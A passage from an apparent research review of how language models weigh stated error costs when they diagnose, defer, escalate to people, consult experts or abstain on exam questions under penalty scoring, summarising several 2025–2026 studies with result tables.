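| 30% | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 | defer | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.50 | diagnose | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Multiplying down the last two columns gives 0.19 for a miss cost of 4 and 0.11 for a miss cost of 1, so a miss cost of 4 fits these choices better. Most of the difference comes from the deferral at 30%. If misses were no worse than false alarms, ruling the condition out would have had the lowest expected cost for that patient. A computer repeats the comparison over many possible costs and many patients.

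The method works poorly when a model makes the same choice for nearly every patient. Without stated costs, some models deferred almost every time in some of the tasks, and the recovered cost of deferral fell close to zero. With so few diagnoses, there is also little evidence of how these models would weigh a miss against a false alarm.

### How far stated costs moved the choices

The researchers then stated various sets of costs in the prompt and recovered the ratios again. They measured how far each model moved from its default ratio toward the stated one on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally. For example, if a model by default treats a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm (2:1) and the prompt states 8:1, the target is two doublings away. A model that ends at 4:1 has gone halfway, which is a damped response. The researchers counted 80% to 120% of the distance as approximately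 on target, which in this example means a recovered ratio between about 6:1 and 10.6:1.

Both ratios usually moved in the right direction, but how far they moved varied widely. GPT-5 at high reasoning reached the target more often than the other models, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. At minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely to fall short. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, so its share must have been above 25%. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Movement in the wrong direction was more common for the ratio of misses to false alarms than for the cost of deferral.

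These categories depend on a model's default ratio. If the default is 7:1 and the target is 8:1, the model must end up between about 7.8:1 and 8.2:1 to count as on target, and a slight drop to 6.9:1 counts as moving the wrong way. Some of the wrong-way and overshooting cases may therefore be small errors near the target.

The results look worse than those for triage, where GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the stated ratio closely over most of its range. The newer models used for triage and the option to defer in diagnosis may each explain part of the gap. It probably also mattered that the diagnosis prompt, unlike the triage prompt, only asked the model to "consider" a list of losses, not to minimise them. The diagnosis prompt also defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition. If a miss costs eight times as much as a false alarm and deferral also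 has a high cost, the right answer for a patient with a 20% chance of having the condition is "yes", even though the patient probably doesn't have it. A model that took the definition literally would answer "no" whatever the costs were. This could explain why the ratio of misses to false alarms was harder to steer than deferral, since the deferral question had no such definition.

### Predicted and realised benefit

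The recovered costs can be used to predict how much stating costs in a prompt will help. The researchers took the model's elicited probabilities, replaced its default costs with the stated ones, and calculated how much the total loss should fall if the model chose accordingly. They compared this with the fall they observed after actually stating the costs. Larger predicted reductions tended to go with larger observed ones, with a correlation of 0.56 across models, tasks and cost settings, but the prediction accounted for only about a third of the variation.

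They then made a second calculation using the costs inferred from the model's choices after the prompt, and the correlation rose to 0.91. Suppose, ignoring deferral, that the model with a default of 2:1 is given a prompt that states 8:1. Its threshold for diagnosing the condition should drop from 33% to 11%, and the first calculation counts its decisions as correct for every patient in between. If the model moves only to 4:1, its threshold drops to 20%, and the second calculation counts its decisions as correct only for those between 20% and 33%.

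The team concludes that most of the shortfall arose because models adopted the stated costs imperfectly, not because they made erratic choices that no set of costs could explain. That seems right, but the 0.91 is high partly because the second calculation uses costs fitted to the same choices whose results it predicts. That calculation can explain a benefit afterwards but cannot forecast one, so 0.56 is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to put costs in a prompt.

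### What models report about their own trade-offs

The researchers also asked each model directly to put numbers on the three costs, once for the condition in general and once for each patient. They checked how often those costs, combined with the elicited probability, would have led to the choice the model made. The table compares these match rates with the rates for costs recovered from the model's choices. The last two columns are for prompts that also supplied a probability.

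| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, this patient | Recovered costs, plain prompt | Recovered costs, model's own probability supplied | Recovered costs, reference probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
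| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The costs that the models reported matched 24% to 60% of their choices, while costs inferred from their choices matched 61% to 82%. Picking at random among the three options would match a third. Every model rated misses as worse, relative to false alarms, than its choices implied. Asking about a specific patient did not reliably improve the match, and made it worse for DeepSeek R1.

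This comparison favors the recovered costs because the researchers derived them from the model's choices. The recovered costs also score well whenever a model keeps making the same choice. For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, they matched 98.6% of choices and the self-reported costs matched none, as one would expect if the model gave nearly every patient the same answer. For Llama, the recovered costs matched 61.3% of choices, barely more than the 60.4% matched by its self-reported costs for each patient. No single set of costs fitted Llama's choices well, so it had no stable trade-off to report.

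The researchers interpret the answers as a model's report of the costs it is using, but their prompt asked "what do you think the relative costs should be". A doctor could honestly answer that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still give misses less weight than that in practice. The experiment therefore shows that a model's answer about what the costs should be is a poor guide to its choices, but not that a model would misdescribe those choices if asked about them directly.

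Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the agreement between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on how researchers elicit them. When models could abstain from the choices meant to reveal their preferences, they stayed neutral so often that the correlation fell to near zero or below. The diagnosis experiment also let models defer, and they often did, so some of the mismatch might disappear in a test with only two options.

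### The effect of adding a probability to the prompt

A better estimate of the risk, perhaps from a statistical model trained on local patients, can also improve a recommendation. In principle, supplying one should correct the probability without changing the trade-off. The researchers added a line with the reference probability to the plain decision prompt, which mentioned no costs, and recovered the model's costs again. Another version of the prompt instead gave the probability elicited from the model itself.

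In both versions, the models deferred less and committed to a diagnosis more often, as if the cost of deferral had risen relative to that of a false alarm. Their choices also became far more consistent. For GPT-5 at high reasoning with its own probability in the prompt, a single set of costs explained the choice for every patient.

That second version is more surprising, because the model had produced the number itself, so it added no new information about the patient. The form of the question may explain the result. The prompt asks whether the model can make a decision, and a model given a precise probability may be more likely to answer yes than one given only a list of findings. The team did not vary the question, so this explanation is untested.

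This side effect makes it harder to predict the gains from better probabilities. When the researchers replaced the elicited probabilities with the reference ones and kept the default costs fixed, the predicted gains correlated weakly and negatively with the real gains (−0.26). When they also replaced the default costs with those the model acted on after seeing the probability, the correlation was 0.75. A clinic that adds a risk score to its prompts might therefore find that the model orders fewer follow-up tests, even though nobody asked it to treat tests as more costly.

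Recovered costs therefore depend on both the model and the prompt. Economists at the Federal Reserve found a similar dependence outside medicine. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used simple games about dividing money to estimate how strongly models avoided unequal splits. The estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than in similar experiments with people, but the models chose differently once the researchers masked the social setting of the game.

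### Whether the elicited probability can stand in for belief

If a model acts on one estimate of the risk and writes down another, the recovered costs will absorb the difference. The researchers tried several checks:

- They added random noise to the probabilities. Noise that changed them by about 10% on average shifted the median recovered ratios by 2.5% at most.
- They averaged five answers for each patient instead of using one, and the default ratios changed by less than 2%.
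- They elicited the probabilities again with the costs in the prompt. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the typical gap from the original answers was 0.11, hardly more than the 0.09 between repeated answers to the same prompt. It was 0.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.22 for Llama, against 0.09 and 0.10 for repeats, which suggests a belief shift in both.

The recovered ratios were similar with either set of probabilities for every model except Llama. For the other three models, the probabilities elicited without stated costs also captured more of the information that influenced the models' choices, so the team used those probabilities in its main analysis.

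In a companion study from February 2026, Yamin and colleagues tested the elicited probabilities more directly, using the same models and clinical areas. They set two conditions that a reported probability should meet if it guides the model's choices. Neither condition requires assumptions about the model's costs.

The first is that the reported probability should include all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30% probability, for example, those it diagnoses with the condition should be ill no more often than those it does not. If they are ill more often, the model's choices reflect information that the probability leaves out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help.

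The size of the failure varied by model and task. To measure it, the researchers trained a statistical predictor of the true condition on the elicited probability alone, then added the model's choice and recorded how much the error fell. The average reduction was about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. By task, it ranged from 2% for fever to 16% for heart disease. DeepSeek R1 had a 22% reduction on heart disease despite its low average, so a low average does not make a model's probabilities trustworthy for every task.

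A failure does not necessarily mean that the reported probability is wrong. If a model treated a miss as worse in older patients, and older patients were more often ill, its choices would help predict illness even after accounting for its stated probability. This would be true even if that probability reflected everything the model knew. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether a model has such a preference or knowledge it did not report. They assume that costs depend only on the action and the true condition, and attribute any remaining pattern in the choices to the model's beliefs.

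The second condition is that choices should change with the probability. With two options, the share of positive diagnoses should rise as the probability rises. With three, deferrals can rise and then fall, so the researchers checked whether the options could be ranked so that choices shifted steadily, as the probability rose, towards those that are more valuable when the patient is ill. The shift was clear in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and one, Llama on fever, went against it.

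The probabilities were less consistent when the researchers compared them with each other. Suppose half of all patients have a certain symptom, and the risk is 40% with it and 10% without it. If a model doesn't know whether a patient has the symptom, it should then estimate the risk at 25%. All the models deviated from this rule by more than a statistical predictor trained on the reference probabilities typically did, and the models whose choices best fitted their probabilities did not necessarily follow it more closely.

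Yamin and colleagues proved that such a test can check nothing beyond the two conditions on choices without looking inside the model or assuming its costs. A model that meets both conditions behaves indistinguishably from a roughly rational decision-maker who believes the reported number. A sufficiently sophisticated model could still pass while deliberately misreporting its estimates.

For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the elicited probability is a reasonable stand-in for the one the model acts on in most of these tasks. It is a doubtful one for Llama, and the heart disease results need care for every model. None of the robustness checks rules out a steady bias, because they rely on random noise and averaging, which only address errors that cancel out. Suppose a model reports odds of illness that are half of those it acts on, and it follows a prompt perfectly by moving its cost ratio from 2:1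 to the stated 8:1. The recovered ratio will appear to move from 4:1 to 16:1, and the researchers will record an overshoot. The fourfold change is still correct, because the bias affects both ends equally. The evidence that stated costs changed the models' choices is therefore more reliable than the count of how often the models reached the target.

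## Acting or asking a person when the cost of an error is stated

The diagnosis experiments relied on the models' reported probabilities, but some models seem to have acted on estimates that differed from the ones they reported. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju reduced this problem by putting an accuracy figure in the prompt. In their experiment, a model predicts a decision that someone made, then either acts on its prediction or escalates to a person.

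### The two-turn protocol

The four main datasets record real human choices. The model predicts whether a guest will keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender will approve a loan, whether crowd workers will label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer will rate higher. There are eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

One loan case describes an applicant who wants $12,000 to consolidate debts and has a credit score of 712, five years of employment and a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3%. The prompt also gives a finding from a decision tree (a simple statistical model that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions), for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with scores above 700. In the first turn, the model gives its reasoning in one sentence and predicts approval or rejection. In the second, it receives its prediction and chooses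 whether to implement it or escalate the case to a person.

The 91% describes a group of applicants, but the model makes a prediction about one of them. If the model predicts rejection, 91% is no longer the chance that the prediction is right. The other details may also make one application much clearer than the group average. The scoring ignores these differences and counts the same choice as correct for every case in a group.

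### Implicit thresholds

When prompts stated no costs, all eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how readily they escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracy levels. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table uses the escalation rule to convert each implicit threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be correct.

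| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% over the whole possible range of accuracy. According to the line, the model would escalate more often than not even if its prediction were certain to be right. No cost ratio justifies that, because acting on such a prediction cannot cause an error. The exact value of a threshold above 100% means little, since it comes from extending a straight line beyond the data and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily.

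Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt, the new model could act on many predictions that the old one would have sent to staff.

### One added sentence about costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that "implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating". They took this to mean four times as much, which makes 75% the correct threshold. (Read literally, "4× more" could mean five times as much, which would make the threshold 80%.) They tested the sentence with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini's reasoning cannot be switched off completely, so they compared its minimal and medium settings. The table gives the share of choices that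 were correct at a 75% threshold.

| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline scores show how often each model's default happened to agree with a 4:1 policy. They are not really error rates, because the baseline prompts gave the models no ratio to follow.

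For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs alone added 1.9 percentage points and reasoning alone took away 0.1, but together they added 16.8. A plausible explanation is that the cost sentence supplies a ratio the model needs and reasoning helps it use that ratio. With reasoning but no stated costs, the model made better predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often by the 4:1 standard.

GPT-5-mini shows little sign of the same interaction. Its separate gains of 11.1 and 8.5 points add up to 19.6, close to the combined gain of 22.4. The paper's introduction says that stating costs alone had no effect. That is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B but not of GPT-5-mini, which gained 11.1 points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju later suggest that GPT-5-mini could use the costs because it still reasons a little at its minimal setting.

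The reasoning runs used 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others. A percentage based on 50 scenarios has a standard error of up to seven points. The figures in the table appear to pool several conditions, so they should be more precise, but the paper gives no error margins for them. The 2.8 points remaining for GPT-5-mini could easily be noise, while Qwen's 15-point interaction is less likely to be noise.

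A bigger weakness is that the prompting test used only one ratio and two models, both with implicit thresholds well below 75%. Both models needed to escalate more, so they would have improved even if they had treated the sentence as a general warning about errors. A better test would give the sentence to Llama 3.3 70B, which would have to escalate less to follow a 4:1 ratio. Testing several ratios would also show whether the threshold changes with the stated ratio.

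### Training a model to do the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used several ratios of error cost to escalation cost when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it on worked answers that showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of escalating. For example, at 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4:1, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. At 20:1 it is 1.8, so the model should escalate.

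The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments at six ratios from 2:1 to 50:1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in every test on all four datasets, including the films it had not seen in training, except on hotel bookings with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3%. The paper attributes the model's only error to a case where acting and escalating cost the same, but 98.3% of 300 samples implies about five wrong answers. Perhaps the same tie came up several times.

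The results on films show that the procedure carries over to a new subject. But the test used the same six ratios as training, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar ratio such as 3:1.

Removing the accuracy statement reduced the score to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the trained procedure and its arithmetic stayed correct, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. These scores overstate how well the model did, because a made-up figure leads to the right choice whenever the threshold is far from that range. At 50:1 the threshold is 98%, so escalating is right for almost any realistic prediction. At 4:1, where the choice depends on the actual accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

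Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to calculate with an accuracy figure given in the prompt, but not to estimate that figure from the case, which an assistant would have to do when the prompt doesn't include one.

### Estimating one's own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined this missing ability indirectly, by running the original eight models without the accuracy statement. If a model escalated 40% of cases both without a stated accuracy and with a stated accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loans and 27 points too high on some comments.

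This inference assumes that a model applies the same threshold whether or not the prompt gives a percentage. A model that normally acts, and escalates only when the prompt gives a low percentage, would look overconfident even if it made no estimate.

Other evidence suggests that models' confidence does affect such choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low, although a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold it was told to use.

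Another approach is to estimate accuracy outside the model. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small classifier to predict whether a language model's content-moderation verdict was correct. The classifier used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had flagged missing evidence or an unclear policy. Ordinary software then sent verdicts that scored below a cut-off to human reviewers. The cut-off was chosen to minimise the combined cost of errors and reviews. This method lowered costs compared with existing measures of uncertainty, but it requires verdicts that people have already checked.

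### Tests with more cost settings

A later paper, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. The prompts combined three levels of expert accuracy, three fixed fees and six waiting costs, for 54 settings. The models had to judge their own chances of being right. If the expert is right 80% of the time and consulting deducts 0.3 points, asking is worth 0.5 points on average, so the model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 50%.

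At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, asking always scored worse than answering, because even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points at best, while a wrong answer of its own scored zero. The seven models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. This result doesn't depend on any estimate of the models' confidence. You and colleagues included only models that asked on 5% to 95% of questions when help was free, but they also ran a broader survey of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and in 16 of these the rate of asking at the highest cost was clearly above 50%.

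When the waiting cost rose slightly, from zero to 0.1 points, four of the seven models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often, though under the rule they should have asked less. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 also asked users more clarifying questions as the stated cost of asking rose.

The seven models asked more often on questions where they were less confident, but they largely ignored the expert's reliability. When consultation was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Arithmetic was part of the problem. When You and colleagues removed the questions and stated only both accuracies and the cost, the models chose the better option on just 59% to 69% of trials, where always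 choosing the same option would score 50%. When the prompt stated the expected score of each option, they chose correctly on 83% to 99.7% of trials.

You and colleagues had switched reasoning off in these seven models, so their results resemble Qwen3.5-9B's weak response to costs without reasoning. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the role of reasoning in a game with three boxes, one of which contained a prize. The model could pick a box at once or check boxes first, but each check reduced the value of the prize. With both reasoning and the probability for each box, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games. With reasoning alone it did so in 23%, with probabilities alone in 20%, and with neither in 11%. The low score for reasoning alone is unsurprising, since a player needs the probabilities to find the best strategy. The 20% is more informative about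 the effect of reasoning, because the model already had every number it needed.

Newer models can apply a stated threshold and still choose badly if the costs also change the probabilities they report. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to accept or reject proposed software changes. Each prompt gave the error costs and the resulting threshold, and the model reported a probability of failure along with its decision. When accepting a faulty change became ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, the reported probabilities moved by 14 to 17 points on average, in directions that varied by model. For three of the four models, this exceeded the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. These shifts do not show that the models' underlying estimates changed. Mistral's model, for example,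 often gave the exact threshold printed in the prompt as its probability, and Kudum and colleagues could not tell whether it had copied the number, been influenced by it or picked a probability to fit its decision.

Those shifts in reported probabilities increased the models' losses. Half of the proposed changes were faulty, and rejecting all of them would have lost one unit per pair of good and faulty changes. The models' own decisions lost 1.4 to 3.7 units per pair, although three of the four models followed the threshold, given their reported probabilities, in at least 88% of cases. Kudum and colleagues then had software apply the 10:1 threshold to probabilities that the same models had reported when the error costs were equal. The loss fell to between 1.0 and 1.13 units, mostly because the software rejected almost every change.

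In a separate test where eight models could consult a larger one, You and colleagues also had software decide when to do so. With the candidate answers held fixed, a rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Using the model's confidence on each question gave the rule no measurable advantage over using the model's average accuracy on earlier questions, so nearly all of the gain came from applying the costs correctly.

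## Answering or abstaining when wrong answers carry a stated penalty

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the prompt states how many points a model gains for a right answer to an exam question and loses for a wrong one. The model can also decline to answer and score zero, whereas consulting an expert always carries a penalty.

### Six scoring rules for the same questions

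Wu and colleagues tested three 2024 models on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They told each model to score as high as possible, to reason first, and to finish with a letter from A to D, or N to refuse. They also offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble, in which one of four boxes held a prize and the model could open one box or none. The table shows the share of refusals under each scoring rule.

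| Points for a correct / wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-4o, questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro, questions | All three, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
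| 1 / 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Refusals mostly rose with the penalty, as they should, but only Claude's rose by much. The 0 / −1 rule is the clearest test of whether the models refused often enough, because a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. The models still answered 58% to 94% of the questions, although their scores without a refusal option imply that they got only 52% to 57% right. Under the last three rules, a blind guess either gains points on average or risks nothing, so every refusal gives up points on average. For 1 / −8 and 1 / −4, the right number of refusals depends on how sure each model was of each answer, which can't be determined from the refusal rates alone.

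Wu and colleagues read 100 of the written answers to find out what had gone wrong. Only four included an expected-score calculation, all correct. The other 96 relied on a loose judgement. In one of these, the model gave its confidence as 95% under the 1 / −8 rule and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average. In the gamble, 95 of 100 answers included the expected-score calculation.

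Their explanation is that the task requires solving the question, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs, and that the models can weigh payoffs but do not reliably do so when they also have to solve a question. The gamble is also easier because the chance of winning is plainly 25%, whereas a model has to estimate its chance of answering a chemistry question correctly. That difference could explain much of the gap under 1 / −8 and 1 / −4, but not the gap under 0 / −1, where abstaining is the better choice unless the model is certain. The 0 / −1 comparison therefore supports their explanation best.

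### Splitting the decision into separate queries

If the models fail to combine the skills, asking for one skill at a time should help. Wu and colleagues first asked the model for an answer. In a second query, they showed it that answer and asked for its confidence, from 0% to 100%. In a third, they gave it the answer, the confidence and the scoring rule, and asked whether to submit the answer or refuse.

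They compared this chain of queries with three single prompts. One left out the scoring rule and the option to refuse, another stated both, and a "stepwise" prompt asked for all three steps in one reply. The table shows average scores for six models under the 1 / −8 rule. Answering every question correctly scores 1, and refusing every question scores 0. MMLU covers 57 general subjects, and MedQA's questions come from medical licensing exams.

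| Question set | No scoring rule | Scoring rule stated | Stepwise, one prompt | Separate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

Stating the rule raised the score in 34 of the 36 combinations of model, question set and penalty (4 or 8), but usually only slightly. Separate queries helped far more, with GPT-4o's score on GPQA rising from −3.21 to −0.05. Even so, a model that refused every question would have scored higher than the separate queries did on average on both MedQA and GPQA.

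The stepwise prompt named the same three steps but brought little or no gain. Wu and colleagues suggest that models follow several instructions at once less reliably than one. The last query in the chain also resembles the gamble, since the model already has the answer and its probability and only has to choose whether to answer. Models explicitly calculated the expected score much more often with separate queries, but not with the stepwise prompt.

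The newest models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models from early 2025. On GPQA under 1 / −8 scoring, separate queries raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Reasoning alone therefore did not solve the problem for these two models, although some later reasoning models followed stated cost ratios closely in the triage experiment.

Separate queries take longer and cost more. They also lower the score when even a guess is worth making, because the models still refuse some questions. Under rules such as 8 / −1, the plain prompt without a refusal option therefore scored best. Wu and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in these cases, which a developer can identify from the payoffs before running the model.

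### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, used a much wider range of penalties, from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer against one point for a correct one, so the confidence needed to justify answering ranged from 9% to 99%. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), expert questions that the models mostly got wrong; GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA; and GSM8K, school mathematics problems that they mostly got right.

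The models answered almost everything at every penalty, so Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told them to use the stated confidence when deciding and to abstain if it was too low. This hardly changed how often they abstained. Each prompt gave the scoring rule but not the confidence threshold below which to abstain, so the models had to work that out.

Wang and colleagues used two measures to compare decisions across penalties. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that follow the abstention rule, given the model's stated confidence. Normalised regret is zero when a decision follows the rule, and otherwise equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

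Suppose the penalty is 10, which puts the threshold at 10/11, or 90.9%. A model answers three questions and states confidences of 95%, 70% and 40%. Only the first answer follows the rule, so policy consistency is one third. The regrets are 0, 0.209 and 0.509, which average 0.239. The second regret can also be calculated from expected points. Answering at 70% confidence is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points, 2.3 worse than abstaining, and dividing that gap by 11 (one plus the penalty) gives 0.209. Without this division, the largest penalties would dominate any average across penalties.

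The next table shows results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Utility is the actual score per question, also divided by one plus the penalty. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept the models' answers and stated confidences but used the abstention rule to choose which answers to submit.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Utility of the model's decisions | Utility with the rule applied |
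|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Regret depends on a model's stated confidence, not on whether its answers are right, so low regret indicates good decisions only if that confidence is accurate. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models and one of the worse utilities, because it reported near certainty in answers that were mostly wrong.

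On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was too low. At penalties of 10 and above, that confidence averaged 81%, and the model followed the rule only 2% of the time because it kept answering when the rule called for abstaining. But its answers were usually right, and its utility was slightly higher (0.005) than following the rule would have produced (0.002).

### Why the models kept answering

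One explanation, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that most established benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can gain points and cannot lose any. Models tuned to do well on such tests would learn to answer even when unsure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want confidence targets added to the tests developers already use, including SWE-bench, which grades software patches, and not only to specialised tests of false answers.

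This fits RiskEval, where models almost never abstained, but the evidence for it here is indirect because neither Wang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared models trained with different rewards. Models that almost always declined a bad bet on boxes have not learned to take every risk, so any habit of answering must be tied to questions.

A second possibility is that the confidence a model states has little effect on what it does. Smolin and Wilder cite Pal and colleagues as finding that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's own results are more favourable to stated probabilities, at least for the most capable models, so a model could report a reasonable probability and still not use it when choosing.

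Overconfidence would produce the same behaviour. A model that believes it is 95% likely to be right should answer at a penalty of 10, even if that belief is mistaken. The HLE results allow a rough division between losses from overconfidence and losses from decisions that contradict the model's stated confidence, both measured against always abstaining, which scores zero. GPT-5-mini scored 0.54 below zero. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have recovered 0.45 of that, and the remaining 0.09 came from overconfidence. For Qwen3-Next, overconfidence accounts for 0.37 of the 0.79 loss, or almost half. Across all ten models, the rule would have recovered between 40% and 99% of the loss. Most of the loss therefore came from decisions that contradicted stated confidence, but some models would still have had a large loss if they had followed the rule.

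The prompt's wording may also have contributed. RiskEval's standard prompt offers the option to abstain and then asks the model to "provide your best answer", which could encourage it to answer.

### Later tests of a changed scoring rule

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of permission to abstain from the effect of the size of the stakes. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scoring rule, from Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, and the model is instructed to abstain if its chance of being right is below t. This is equivalent to RiskEval's rule with a penalty of t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3.

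At that threshold the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it, so the 91% rate doesn't show that the models became more careful because of the penalty for errors.

The same problem appeared on individual questions. If a model's confidence stays fixed, it shouldn't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. One version reversed itself this way on 40% of questions, though the average was 13.5%. Moon notes that random variation, or a change in belief caused by the stated threshold, could explain some of these reversals.

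Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt contained the numbers but no question, a weaker version of the contrast that Wu and colleagues found. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models in a supplementary test, scored 0.46 when given the probability. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points. This difference is hard to explain if the model can't compare a probability with a threshold, and it is consistent with the view that the difficulty lies in combining steps.

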